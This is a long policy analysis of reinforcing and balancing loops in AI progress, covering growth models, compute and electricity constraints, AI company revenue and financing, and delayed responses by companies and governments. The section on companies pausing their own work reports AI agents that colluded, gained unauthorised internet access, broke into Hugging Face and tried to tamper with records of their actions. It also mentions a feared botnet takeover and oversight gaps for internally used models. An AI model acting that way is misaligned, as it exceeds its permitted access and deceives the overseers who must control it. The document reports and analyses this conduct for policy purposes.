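In this version, growth becomes explosive if AI does more than about 14% of tasks in every sector. Davidson and colleagues calculate a threshold of 13% using the full condition, which also accounts for labour's share of income. Growth rises steeply even below the threshold, and they find that automating 8% of tasks is enough to double the economy's long-run growth rate.

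Hardware research has a large influence because its returns have been high. In the simplified version, automating a hardware research task counts five times as much as automating one in ordinary production. Using their own calibration, Davidson and colleagues estimate the factor at about ten.

### The six-year simulation

The last row of the table corresponds to a simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to recent trends in AI progress. In this simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years, meaning that output in the model becomes infinite.

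The simulation takes full automation of software research as an input, so the six years don't indicate when companies will achieve it. In the simplified condition, the 5% contributes 0.3 to the total, which lowers the software return needed for explosive growth from 1 to 0.7. If automating only the thinking in hardware research lowered the hardware return from 5 to 2, the contribution would fall to 0.15, and the software return would have to exceed 0.85.

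Experimental compute could make a larger difference. Ho and Whitfill calculated that a fixed supply would cut the software return by a factor of three. That would lower a software return of 1.2 to 0.4 and the total to 0.7, which is too little for explosive growth. Here the supply of compute is growing, so the reduction would be smaller, but nobody knows by how much.

The result also depends on how human and AI work combine. Davidson and colleagues use the standard Cobb-Douglas formula, in which a given percentage increase in AI labour raises output by a fixed percentage, however much AI labour there already is. If AI does 5% of the tasks, a thousandfold increase in AI labour raises output by about 41%, and the next thousandfold increase raises it by another 41%. If some human tasks are bottlenecks, the second increase would add less than the first, because people would still be doing the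 other 95% of tasks at their old pace.

Davidson and colleagues show that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. This answers the objection in principle, but it swaps an assumption about how tasks combine for one about how fast automation will proceed. The six-year calculation leaves bottlenecks out. They call it illustrative and note that growth could take many decades to become infinite if the loops are only just strong enough.

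Construction time is another reason to doubt the date. In growth models of this type, investment usually becomes working equipment without a long wait, but a chip factory takes years to build and a data centre may have to wait for electricity. Such delays could postpone the acceleration considerably without changing whether the loops are strong enough to cause it.

The paper also does not independently support Forethought's probabilities. Forethought's estimate of the software return comes from earlier work by two of the paper's four authors, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, and Davidson works at Forethought.

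### Electricity, memory and the grid

The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, projects that data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports that this is double the current level. An earlier IEA report, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, projected that consumption would grow from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, and that consumption by AI-focused data centres would triple.

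Those projections are hard to reconcile with the current growth of compute. If the stock of AI compute kept doubling every seven months, it would grow about 380-fold in five years. If electricity use only tripled in that time, each unit of electricity would have to power about 130 times as much computing. That is more than the hundredfold improvement that Forethought thinks remains possible with current chip technology. If the IEA is roughly right about electricity, the growth of compute will probably slow well before 2030.

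Several shortages already limit data centre construction. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to the processor quickly, and the IEA expects a shortage of it to last until at least the end of 2027. Advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one component, is also scarce. A company that has enough chips may still lack the electrical transformers to power them. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* also reports that the number of new projects is straining planning systems and delaying grid connections.

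Some American developers are trying to avoid the wait by generating electricity from gas on site. They need 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre uses, to keep the supply reliable when demand changes or equipment fails. But orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, and the IEA doubts that on-site generation will be faster for the industry as a whole. Only about a fifth of these projects have started clearing land or building.

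Planned data centres would need far more electricity than the grid can quickly supply. Fewer than 100 large AI projects would together need 50 gigawatts, about as much as the UK's peak demand, according to Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026), a Chinese news report on the IEA's November outlook. Running at full power all year, they would use about 440 terawatt-hours, nearly all the growth the IEA expects in data centres' electricity use worldwide by 2030.

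Part of the grid shortage could ease without new power lines. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* reports that more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are waiting for connections worldwide, including wind and solar farms, batteries and data centres. It estimates that better grid technology and more flexible rules could make room for up to 1,600 gigawatts of them in the near term. For example, a data centre may be able to connect sooner if it agrees to use less power when demand is high. AI can also help operators carry more electricity over existing lines, which adds a small reinforcing loop.

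Shortages also create a balancing loop by encouraging manufacturers to expand. The IEA thinks current bottlenecks make very fast growth less likely in the next few years, but that growth could speed up after 2030 as investment relieves them. Until then, companies have a strong reason to get more out of each unit of electricity. The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, through better software and chips. But work by AI agents can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query, so greater efficiency has not reduced total demand.

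## Deployment as a source of money and data

Chips, factories and power plants cost money years before the models that use them earn any. AI companies get this money from customers, and from investors who expect more customers later. A better model attracts more users, whose payments help attract investment, and the company spends the money on compute and data for the next model. Use of the model also generates data that can improve its successor.

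### The money loop inside one company

80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* explains why this loop could be strong. A company with twice the inference compute can run twice as many copies of a model, which might earn almost twice as much. If it also has twice the training compute, each copy is more capable and can earn more. Frontier companies have been increasing their compute about three- to fourfold a year and their revenue about four- to fivefold.

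Taking the middle of each range, 1% more compute has come with about 1.2% more revenue. This suggests the loop can sustain itself, but it doesn't account for improvements in algorithms over the same period. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, effective compute grew more than tenfold a year, and 1% more of it came with only about 0.64% more revenue. Both figures are correlations, and companies were also hiring sales staff and building products such as coding agents, which could also have raised revenue.

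The loop can run at one company long before it shows up in national output. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, output can be either a country's GDP or one company's revenue, and they consider it self-evident that the loop is already running at the company level. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns about $68 billion a year, twelve times as much as a year earlier. That is about 0.2% of US output, so the company could keep growing very fast for some time without noticeably changing national output.

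The company version assumes that the buyer is too small to affect chip prices much, which may no longer be true of the largest AI companies, since they are all trying to buy at once. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, mainly because compute bought at short notice cost much more than compute under its long-term contracts, according to Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). When the whole industry expands, each extra dollar of revenue buys less compute.

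### How much a better model earns

OpenAI's recent revenue suggests how much can depend on a single release. The data vendor TickerTrends (2026), in *TickerTrends Tracked a Slowdown in OpenAI's ARR Growth*, estimates that the company's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $44.5 billion on 27 August to $55.2 billion on 2 October, a period that included the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It rose by less than 2% over the next eight weeks.

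Reports from inside the company also show that growth nearly stopped, although they put revenue at a different level from the previous estimate. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's target. The *Journal*'s sources largely blamed the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2 and said that customers had not increased their spending.

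Anthropic's growth has also been uneven. The table combines figures from Nolan; *Anthropic*, by the research firm Sacra; and *AI*, a newsletter post by Parekh (2026) on the company's share prospectus. The figures for the second and fourth quarters of 2025 are approximate because they come from subtracting the other quarters from published totals.

| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | Growth over the previous quarter |
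|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | $0.8 billion | About 110% |
| July to September 2025 | $1.4 billion | About 80% |
| October to December 2025 | $2.0 billion | About 45% |
| January to March 2026 | $4.7 billion | About 130% |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% |

The 47% is close to the growth rate at the end of 2025, although commentators saw it as a sharp slowdown. Growth was unusually fast in the first half of 2026. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that the number of customers paying more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900. Revenue rose by roughly the same proportion, which suggests that the growth came mostly from new large customers rather than from higher spending by existing ones.

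Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links the slower third quarter to how Anthropic's models compared with its rivals' models. Users disliked several Claude releases, while GPT-6 Astra impressed them. If this is right, a company's revenue depends partly on its lead over its rivals, and some of the revenue it gains comes from them. Adding up the feedback loops of individual companies would then overstate how strongly better models raise the industry's total revenue.

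Competition also lowers prices. Anthropic estimates that price cuts and discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. Cheaper models may attract more users, but the developer then earns less from each improvement than its value to customers would suggest.

### Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic's first public share sale, in November 2026, shows how revenue, expectations and compute are connected. The company priced its shares at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78. It sold about 956 million shares for $79 billion, and its founders sold another 24 million. Strategic partners bought a further $26 billion of shares at the same price (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*). Anthropic therefore raised about $105 billion, around one and a half times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

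Investors paid that much because they expect far higher revenue. The price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, or 22 times its annual revenue at that rate. The shares opened at $111.50 on the first day of trading and closed at $97.17, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That drop reduced the company's market value by about $250 billion, although its models had not changed.

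Most of the money will go to compute. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* that Anthropic has signed deals requiring it to spend about $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure, including $70 billion in the next 12 months. The total equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Spread evenly over ten years, the payments would be about $90 billion a year, more than Anthropic's current annual revenue.

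These figures could give the impression that investors are covering Anthropic's running costs. In fact, its customers have recently been paying for most of the compute it uses:

- Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic about two and a half times its revenue in early 2025, but only 48% of its revenue by spring 2026, as Parekh reports.
- In the first half of 2026, its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used.
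- In the same six months, it raised $110.8 billion from investors and lenders, 28 times as much.
- By the end of June, it had raised $141 billion since its founding and still held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments.

Investors' expectations therefore matter less for the models Anthropic runs today than for the ones it plans to build over the next several years. At the end of September, the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough for about two years of payments at $70 billion a year. It could have trained its next model without the share offering. But the payments will rise as more contracts start, and Anthropic would then need much higher revenue or more outside money.

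OpenAI depends more immediately on investors. Landymore puts the company's latest quarterly operating loss at $13.5 billion. Its annualised revenue is about $50 billion, so it earned at most roughly $12.5 billion that quarter and spent more than two dollars for every dollar it earned.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested in Anthropic, sell it compute, buy access to its models and compete with it (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). When a cloud provider invests a billion dollars and Anthropic spends it on that provider's chips, Anthropic gets more compute and the provider reports more sales, without new demand from outside the industry. This speeds up the loop while confidence lasts, but a loss of confidence would hurt both companies at once.

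The contracts also make it harder for Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic cannot cancel about $441 billion, or 70%, of the $630 billion in infrastructure deals that Tully examined, so it would still have to pay if it delayed a model and lost revenue. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the core of Anthropic's business plan is "closing the loop", or AI building its own successors, and the company warns that it would lose to rivals if it failed. A company in this position can still slow down, but doing so becomes more expensive as its commitments grow.

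### The weak link to economic output

AI companies' revenue is growing much faster than the measurable benefit to their customers. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. Most executives in business surveys also report no effect on productivity so far.

Three explanations could reconcile this with Anthropic's twelvefold growth. The gains may be concentrated in a few kinds of work, especially programming. A survey that asks only whether there is any effect also doesn't measure its size, so the 37% could be gaining much more than they were a year ago. And if every company in an industry uses AI to cut costs, competition might force them to pass the savings on to buyers, leaving profits unchanged.

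A less favourable explanation is that many customers are paying for benefits they expect but have not yet received. In that case, the loop depends on the expectations of both investors, who pay for future revenue, and these customers, who pay for future productivity. The surveys can't show how much of the current revenue comes from such customers. Contract renewals and expansions after a year or two of use would be better evidence of real value.

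Cunningham and colleagues offer a model in which AI research can accelerate without a matching acceleration in the economy. They distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" capabilities, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones feed back into research. Broad capabilities accelerate by themselves only if:

ε(A→Ȧ) + ε(A→C₁) × ε(C₁→Ȧ) + s > 1

Here C₁ stands for narrow capabilities. The additional term s is the percentage change in the effect of algorithmic efficiency on broad capabilities when efficiency rises by 1%. It is negative if better algorithms help less and less with ordinary work. If the first two terms add up to 1.2, algorithms improve at an accelerating rate. But if s is −0.3, the total for broad capabilities is 0.9, so their growth slows.

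In practice, the capabilities useful for AI research overlap with those customers pay for. Programming is both, which may be why AI companies earn so much even though most businesses have noticed little effect from AI. Cunningham and colleagues expect progress on easily checked tasks to affect the real economy, but very unevenly.

### What companies learn from use

Broad capabilities might lag partly because data about ordinary work is scarce, and deployment can supply some of that data. Suppose an insurance company uses an AI agent to draft decisions on claims. An employee accepts some drafts, corrects others and rejects the rest. Each correction shows where the agent went wrong, and later appeals show which decisions were mistaken. If the developer could train on these records, it could make the next agent better at handling claims, so more insurers would use it and produce more records.

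The strength of this loop depends on how quickly the value of additional data declines. Suppose that each doubling of the records cuts the agent's errors by 20%. If the first million records bring the error rate to 10%, the second million bring it to 8%, and the next two million bring it to 6.4%. At this rate, 1% more data reduces errors by about 0.3%. For the loop to sustain its own acceleration, each 1% reduction in errors would have to increase use by more than 3%. That could happen when an agent first becomes reliable enough to be worth using, but probably not after most insurers have adopted it.

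The feedback loop can also fail to start, because an agent that handles claims badly attracts no users and so generates no data that would help it improve. AI could therefore improve much more at one task than at another of similar difficulty, if an early model happened to be just good enough to attract users for only one of them.

The economists Farboodi, Koh and Xia study how data drives automation. Cunningham and colleagues cite their work to describe a loop in which AI-driven growth generates more data, which improves AI capabilities and then raises growth. They also cite it for the opposite possibility, that a shortage of good data holds capabilities back. Both can be true, because the loop speeds up progress in work where people already use AI and does little for other work.

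Developers cannot train on everything they see. Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms allow it to train on the conversations of individual users who give permission, while its commercial terms exclude business customers' data from training. The customers who bring in the most money may therefore contribute the least training data. A company can still study which tasks customers attempt and how often they succeed, as Anthropic did with about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. It can then write or buy training tasks that target the weaknesses it finds.

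Some people argue that data for most work other than programming can come only from deployment. A programming task can include an automatic test, so a developer can generate millions of such tasks without customers. Nobody can write a similar test for a negotiation, a hiring decision or a treatment plan. The result may take months to appear, and the relevant knowledge is in the files and habits of the organisation that does the work.

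Developers can probably get data for training models on workplace tasks from sources other than deployment. They can pay experts to write and grade examples, buy records from companies, or build simulated workplaces. Skills learned in programming may also carry over to other work. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data, which implies that data would not become a bottleneck. But simulated workplaces leave out much of what makes real work difficult, and experts cannot easily write down everything they know. Deployment is still likely to be the cheapest source of such data for many tasks.

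Limiting the public release of new models could slow the data loop for most occupations while leaving it intact for AI research. If broad capabilities depend on data from use, a company that uses a model only internally will make slower progress in law, medicine or management. AI research is an exception because the company's own researchers are the users. Their corrections and experimental results provide the data needed to improve AI at research, and the company can use that data without an outside customer's permission.

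### How the loop can reverse

A reinforcing loop also amplifies declines. If a new model disappoints, revenue stops growing and investors lower their expectations. The company then has to give up more shares or pay more interest to raise the same amount. It buys less compute, and its next model is more likely to disappoint.

OpenAI has already gone through the first part of this sequence. After its revenue stalled, it struggled to complete a $20 billion funding round despite lowering the target, according to a *Financial Times* report that Landymore cites. The stall has lasted only about two months, and OpenAI points to fast growth in advertising and new opportunities in cybersecurity. There is no evidence yet that the funding shortage has made its models worse.

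Conditions worsened for the rest of the industry too. By the time Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, the Nasdaq 100 index of large, mostly technology companies had fallen 13% from its peak in early October. Stan (2026) notes in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the main US share indexes were at seven-month lows when Anthropic began trading. Several technology companies withdrew plans to sell shares. Ortutay also reports that borrowing had become more expensive, partly because of inflation and partly because AI companies needed so much money.

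The money loop caused only part of the fall, since investors were also reacting to the removal of Nvidia's chief executive and to the prospect of tighter regulation after the US elections. Anthropic still raised a record sum, with investors ordering nearly seven times the shares on offer.

The fall may still have deprived the company of a lot of compute. In the summer, investors had expected a valuation of about $2 trillion. If Anthropic had sold the same fraction of the company at that valuation, it would have raised about $140 billion instead of $105 billion. The $35 billion difference is half of what it has committed to spend on computing in the next 12 months.

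A lower share price takes time to affect AI capabilities, because companies have cash in reserve and their contracts oblige them to keep paying for data centres already under construction. It would mainly reduce orders for later years. Even a severe crash would not remove the chips and models that already exist. If one company failed, others could buy its computing capacity cheaply, which would speed up their work. A crash would therefore slow the growth of the industry's compute much more reliably than it would slow any particular company.

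### Running out of GDP

Even if investors stay confident, AI spending cannot keep growing at its current rate, because it would eventually exceed the output of the whole economy, a limit sometimes called "running out of GDP". Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, equivalent to about $22 billion a year and four times as much as a year earlier. If that growth continued, Anthropic's compute spending alone would exceed 1% of world output within three years and all of world output in a little over six.

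Long before that, spending growth would have to slow towards the growth rate of the economy. Suppose the economy grows by 3% a year and a dollar buys 40% more compute each year. If AI's share of the economy stays constant, compute grows by 44% a year and takes almost two years to double, instead of the current seven months.

The main reply is that AI could make the economy grow much faster, as in the growth model of Davidson and colleagues. 80,000 Hours describes modelling by Epoch AI in which general-purpose robots costing less than $10,000 each raise economic growth to 30% a year, far above historical rates. If hardware kept improving at the same 40% a year, compute would then double about every 14 months, which is still only about half as fast as it grows now.

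The limit does not determine when spending will slow. AI companies still account for a small share of world output, so they could keep up the current pace for a few more years if revenue justified it. 80,000 Hours expects capabilities to level off gradually if revenue falls short or more compute stops improving the models. After AI's share of the economy stopped rising, compute could keep doubling every seven months only if hardware improved much faster than 40% a year. Otherwise, companies would have to rely more on better algorithms to keep up the pace of progress.

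## How companies and governments react, and how late

AI progress also prompts people to try to slow it down or speed it up. This reaction has four steps: a new capability appears, someone notices it, someone with authority decides what to do, and the decision changes how developers build the next models. If the change slows development, the reaction completes a balancing loop. But each step takes time, and the research loop keeps running in the meantime.

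### What a year's delay costs

In *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), Forethought regards any AI that triples a company's pace of software progress as very dangerous. If algorithmic efficiency had been doubling every 12 months, it would then double every four. If a government noticed this at once but needed a year to put a rule into effect, efficiency would grow eightfold in that time, compared with twofold at the old pace.

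| Time before the rule takes effect | Growth if efficiency doubles every 12 months | Growth if efficiency doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.06-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 4 months | 1.3-fold | 2-fold |
| 12 months | 2-fold | 8-fold |
| 24 months | 4-fold | 64-fold |

If the rule then halves the pace of progress, efficiency will have grown about 23-fold by the end of the second year. If the rule had applied from the start, efficiency would have grown only eightfold over the two years. These figures assume a steady pace before the rule. If each doubling instead took three quarters as long as the one before, efficiency would grow nearly 30-fold in the first year.

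A restriction that takes effect late can also last too long. Suppose companies create two months of work for safety testers every month, so the testing backlog grows by a month each month. The government pauses new models when the backlog passes six months and ends the pause when it falls below six months, but each decision takes a year to take effect. The backlog passes six months in month 6, but the pause doesn't start until month 18, when the backlog is 18 months. Testers reduce it to six months by month 30 and clear it by month 36, but the pause lasts until month 42. For its last six months, the pause holds companies back when there is no backlog left to clear. The backlog then starts growing again and reaches 18 months before the next pause. If each decision took effect in one month, the backlog would stay between five and seven months after the first pause began.

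### How long it takes to notice

The first delay is in finding out that progress has sped up. Forethought proposed that companies pause when AI has doubled their pace of software progress, unless they already have strong protections. That would leave some time before the pace triples. But the main warning sign is three years' worth of progress within 18 months, so at exactly double the old pace, a company would need 18 months of data to see it. If efficiency used to double every year, it would grow eightfold in those 18 months.

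Forethought suggests two ways to react sooner. A company could act once it sees a year's worth of progress in six months, if AI is very likely the cause. It could also test whether a new model can do many AI research tasks by itself, which might give early warning of a sudden acceleration.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress that includes expected speed-ups. On 10 November 2026, the company said in an amended securities filing that it had met this threshold, "based on what we expect from future models". Such a trigger can save months because the company doesn't have to wait for data showing the acceleration. Even so, METR considered it plausible that AI had already doubled Anthropic's pace of progress with the July models, about four months before the filing. METR's evaluators spent 11 weeks at the company before estimating the speed-up.

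### The June order and the withdrawal of two models

The US government's main responses in 2026 concerned cybersecurity. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls Claude Mythos Preview, which appeared in April, the clearest evidence that AI had become a matter of national security. In late May, the White House invited AI executives to the signing of an executive order, then abruptly postponed the signing (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). President Trump signed a nearly identical version on 2 June.

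The order calls for a voluntary scheme in which developers let the government examine certain models before giving other trusted partners access. The May draft allowed up to 90 days for this, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed version allows up to 30. Its text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design the scheme and says the order should not be read as a licensing requirement. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Mythos Preview had appeared about four months earlier.

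The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies several possible gaps: major developers could decline to take part, the criteria could cover too few models, or the review could be too short. The order also does little about the research loop. It covers models based on their cyber capabilities, so it would not cover one that excelled at AI research but not at hacking. The 30 days also come before a company shares the model with outsiders, when its own researchers can already be using it.

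The government acted much faster ten days later. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order from the Commerce Department to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers the same day to ensure compliance. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the department lifted the controls on 30 June and that Anthropic planned to begin restoring access the next day.

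Officials could move this quickly because they used an existing legal power against products already on sale. But according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor software flaws, all already known, and said that other public models could find them too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and outsiders cannot check either side's account. The company agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law.

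The order also cut off customers more completely than researchers. Under the order, Anthropic's American staff could have kept using both models to build the next ones. A longer ban would have reduced the company's revenue first. It would have affected research mainly because foreign employees had lost access and, later, because the company had less money for compute.

OpenAI came under similar pressure. On 26 June, it confirmed that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

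### Companies that stopped their own work

In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to take cybersecurity tests separately began working together. Chan and colleagues describe how the agents gained unauthorised internet access, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause its training.

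OpenAI stopped again after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Its November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

Companies can react this quickly because they see the evidence first and need nobody's permission to stop. They also decide for themselves when to start again. Both pauses followed security failures, which are easy to notice. Faster research may not produce such a clear warning, so companies may not know when to pause.

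### The employees' statement and Amodei's essay

On 28 July, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI research. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatures by the next day, and the total later reached 1,386. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. They warn that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control them, and that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

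Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories are asking for preparation rather than an immediate slowdown. Preparation would shorten the delay before a later slowdown could take effect. In personal comments, John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing mechanisms for slowing development before the government gets involved. Another signatory warned that a badly implemented scheme could make things worse.

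Amodei's own position changed within three months. In the June essay, Amodei proposed mandatory tests for powerful models, including tests of their ability to automate AI research, and compared this to aviation regulation. Amodei wrote that more aggressive measures might become necessary "perhaps relatively soon", but thought it too early to adopt them. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the growth of AI capabilities.

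Amodei gave two reasons for the change. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face breach, which had caused little damage but might have been catastrophic with more capable agents. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

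The essay sets out three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Companies give outside evaluators access like that of employees, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
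3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as these can be verified.

Amodei does not want to halt training, but he thinks even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk, because today's models give researchers far more to study than those of 2023. When others first proposed a pause that year, the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of later systems.

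These steps take very different amounts of time. If the danger could arrive in six to 12 months and Congress can take several years to act, as Amodei wrote in June, a new law is unlikely to come in time. A voluntary commitment could come in time, but it binds only the companies that make it. Even if the botnet scenario is too pessimistic and the danger is two years away, a law that took three years would be late.

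Other company leaders responded within two days. Elon Musk agreed publicly, and Altman told OpenAI employees that the company was considering slowing down (Gibson 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and leaving companies to police themselves.

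*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) notes that by November, embedded evaluators had begun work at Anthropic and the White House had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. It also outlines possible legislation with speed limits for automated research.

| What happened | Response | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department order, 12 June | Anthropic disables two models | Hours |
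| Hugging Face breach, July | OpenAI pauses training | Weeks at most |
| Hugging Face breach, July | Amodei calls for slower progress, 12 September | 2 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Agencies reportedly finish the voluntary framework, early August | 4 months |
| AI may have doubled Anthropic's pace, July | Anthropic declares its threshold met, 10 November | 4 months |

In the example where efficiency doubles every four months, a four-month delay allows one doubling. That delay would be tolerable if the responses slowed development, but most of those in the table only created a way to examine models, announced a finding or called for action. No government rule slows AI research yet, so the full delay before one does is unknown.

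### Opposition to data centres

People who live near planned data centres have also slowed AI, by opposing construction. Heatmap Pro, an American research service, counted at least 25 US data centre projects that developers cancelled in 2025 after local opposition, four times as many as in 2024. Together, the cancelled projects would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts, about a tenth of what the world's largest planned AI projects need.

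Residents can oppose a data centre as soon as it is proposed, but blocking it affects AI development only later. If the data centre would have taken two years to build, cancelling it has no effect on computing capacity for the first two years. The developer can also build elsewhere. After Microsoft dropped a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, in October 2025, it said it would look for another in the same region. Cancellations slow the growth of compute only to the extent that replacement sites take longer, cost more or cannot get power.

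Unlike the other reactions, this one is driven by residents' objections to noise, water use and electricity bills. It therefore grows with the number of projects near people's homes, whatever the models can do. Amodei considers hostility to data centres largely an outlet for wider economic worries about AI. If he is right, job losses could strengthen the opposition even where data centres cause little disruption. The opposition could then restrict compute more without being any better targeted at dangerous projects.

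### Reactions that speed AI up

Companies fear their rivals, so one company's progress gives the others a reason to hurry. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma because all the companies might be better off if everyone slowed down, but each can gain by continuing while the others slow. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July statement, wrote that no actor is willing to stop alone.

Secrecy can make this worse. Forethought points out that companies know roughly how much compute their rivals own, which helps them rule out very rapid hidden progress. But they cannot see a rival's algorithms, so once software alone can produce large gains, a company may speed up just because a competitor might have made an advance. Forethought therefore recommends that companies commit in advance to limits on how fast they improve their AI, partly to reassure others. It allows an exception for a company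 that would otherwise fall behind a clearly less cautious rival. The exception makes the commitment easier to accept, but it also means that one reckless company could release several others from their limits.

Governments also speed AI up, sometimes in the same week they try to make it safer. On 5 June, three days after signing the executive order, Trump issued a memorandum to accelerate the use of AI in national security. The Congressional Research Service reports that the memorandum directs agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff. Trump also backed more data centres alongside the September accord, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). When the government restricted access to models in June, Stratfor warned that this could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies. Such arguments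 can weaken restrictions soon after a government imposes them.

Rules can also push in the wrong direction if they cover only the models that companies release. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, examined three laws and one proposal, as they stood in January 2026, and found three ways in which AI used only inside a company can escape oversight. The first is unclear scope:

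- The EU's AI Act seems to cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but exempts those that it develops and uses only for scientific research.
- California's and New York's laws explicitly address internal use, but leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined.
- A proposed federal law would allow enforcement only after a company releases a system externally.

California and New York require quarterly summaries of internal use, but neither state defines which changes between summaries require a new disclosure. Developers can retrain a system or connect it to other systems at any point during those three months. Regulators also depend on companies for information. Users, journalists and independent researchers may find problems in a public model, but they cannot examine one that is used only internally.

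These gaps matter because the research loop runs through internal use. Suppose a law delays a model's release by three months but allows internal use. The company's researchers can still use the model immediately to develop its successor. If release requires costly testing and internal use does not, the company also has a reason to keep its best research models to itself. The delay then widens the gap between what the company can do and what the public knows.

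### What governments could measure and prepare

Chan and colleagues argue that governments have to prepare before an intelligence explosion begins, because it would outpace normal policymaking. They want governments to consider requiring companies to report information that answers three questions:

- **Is an explosion likely?** Companies would report how they divide research spending between people, compute for experiments and compute for AI researchers. This would improve estimates of the return to research. They would also report how much data, training time and tasks that resist automation hold them back.
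- **Has one begun?** Companies would report how much of their research AI produces and how quickly algorithms are improving.
- **Can people still oversee the research?** Companies would report how they decide to expand the internal use of AI researchers, which important decisions those systems influence, and what incidents occur.

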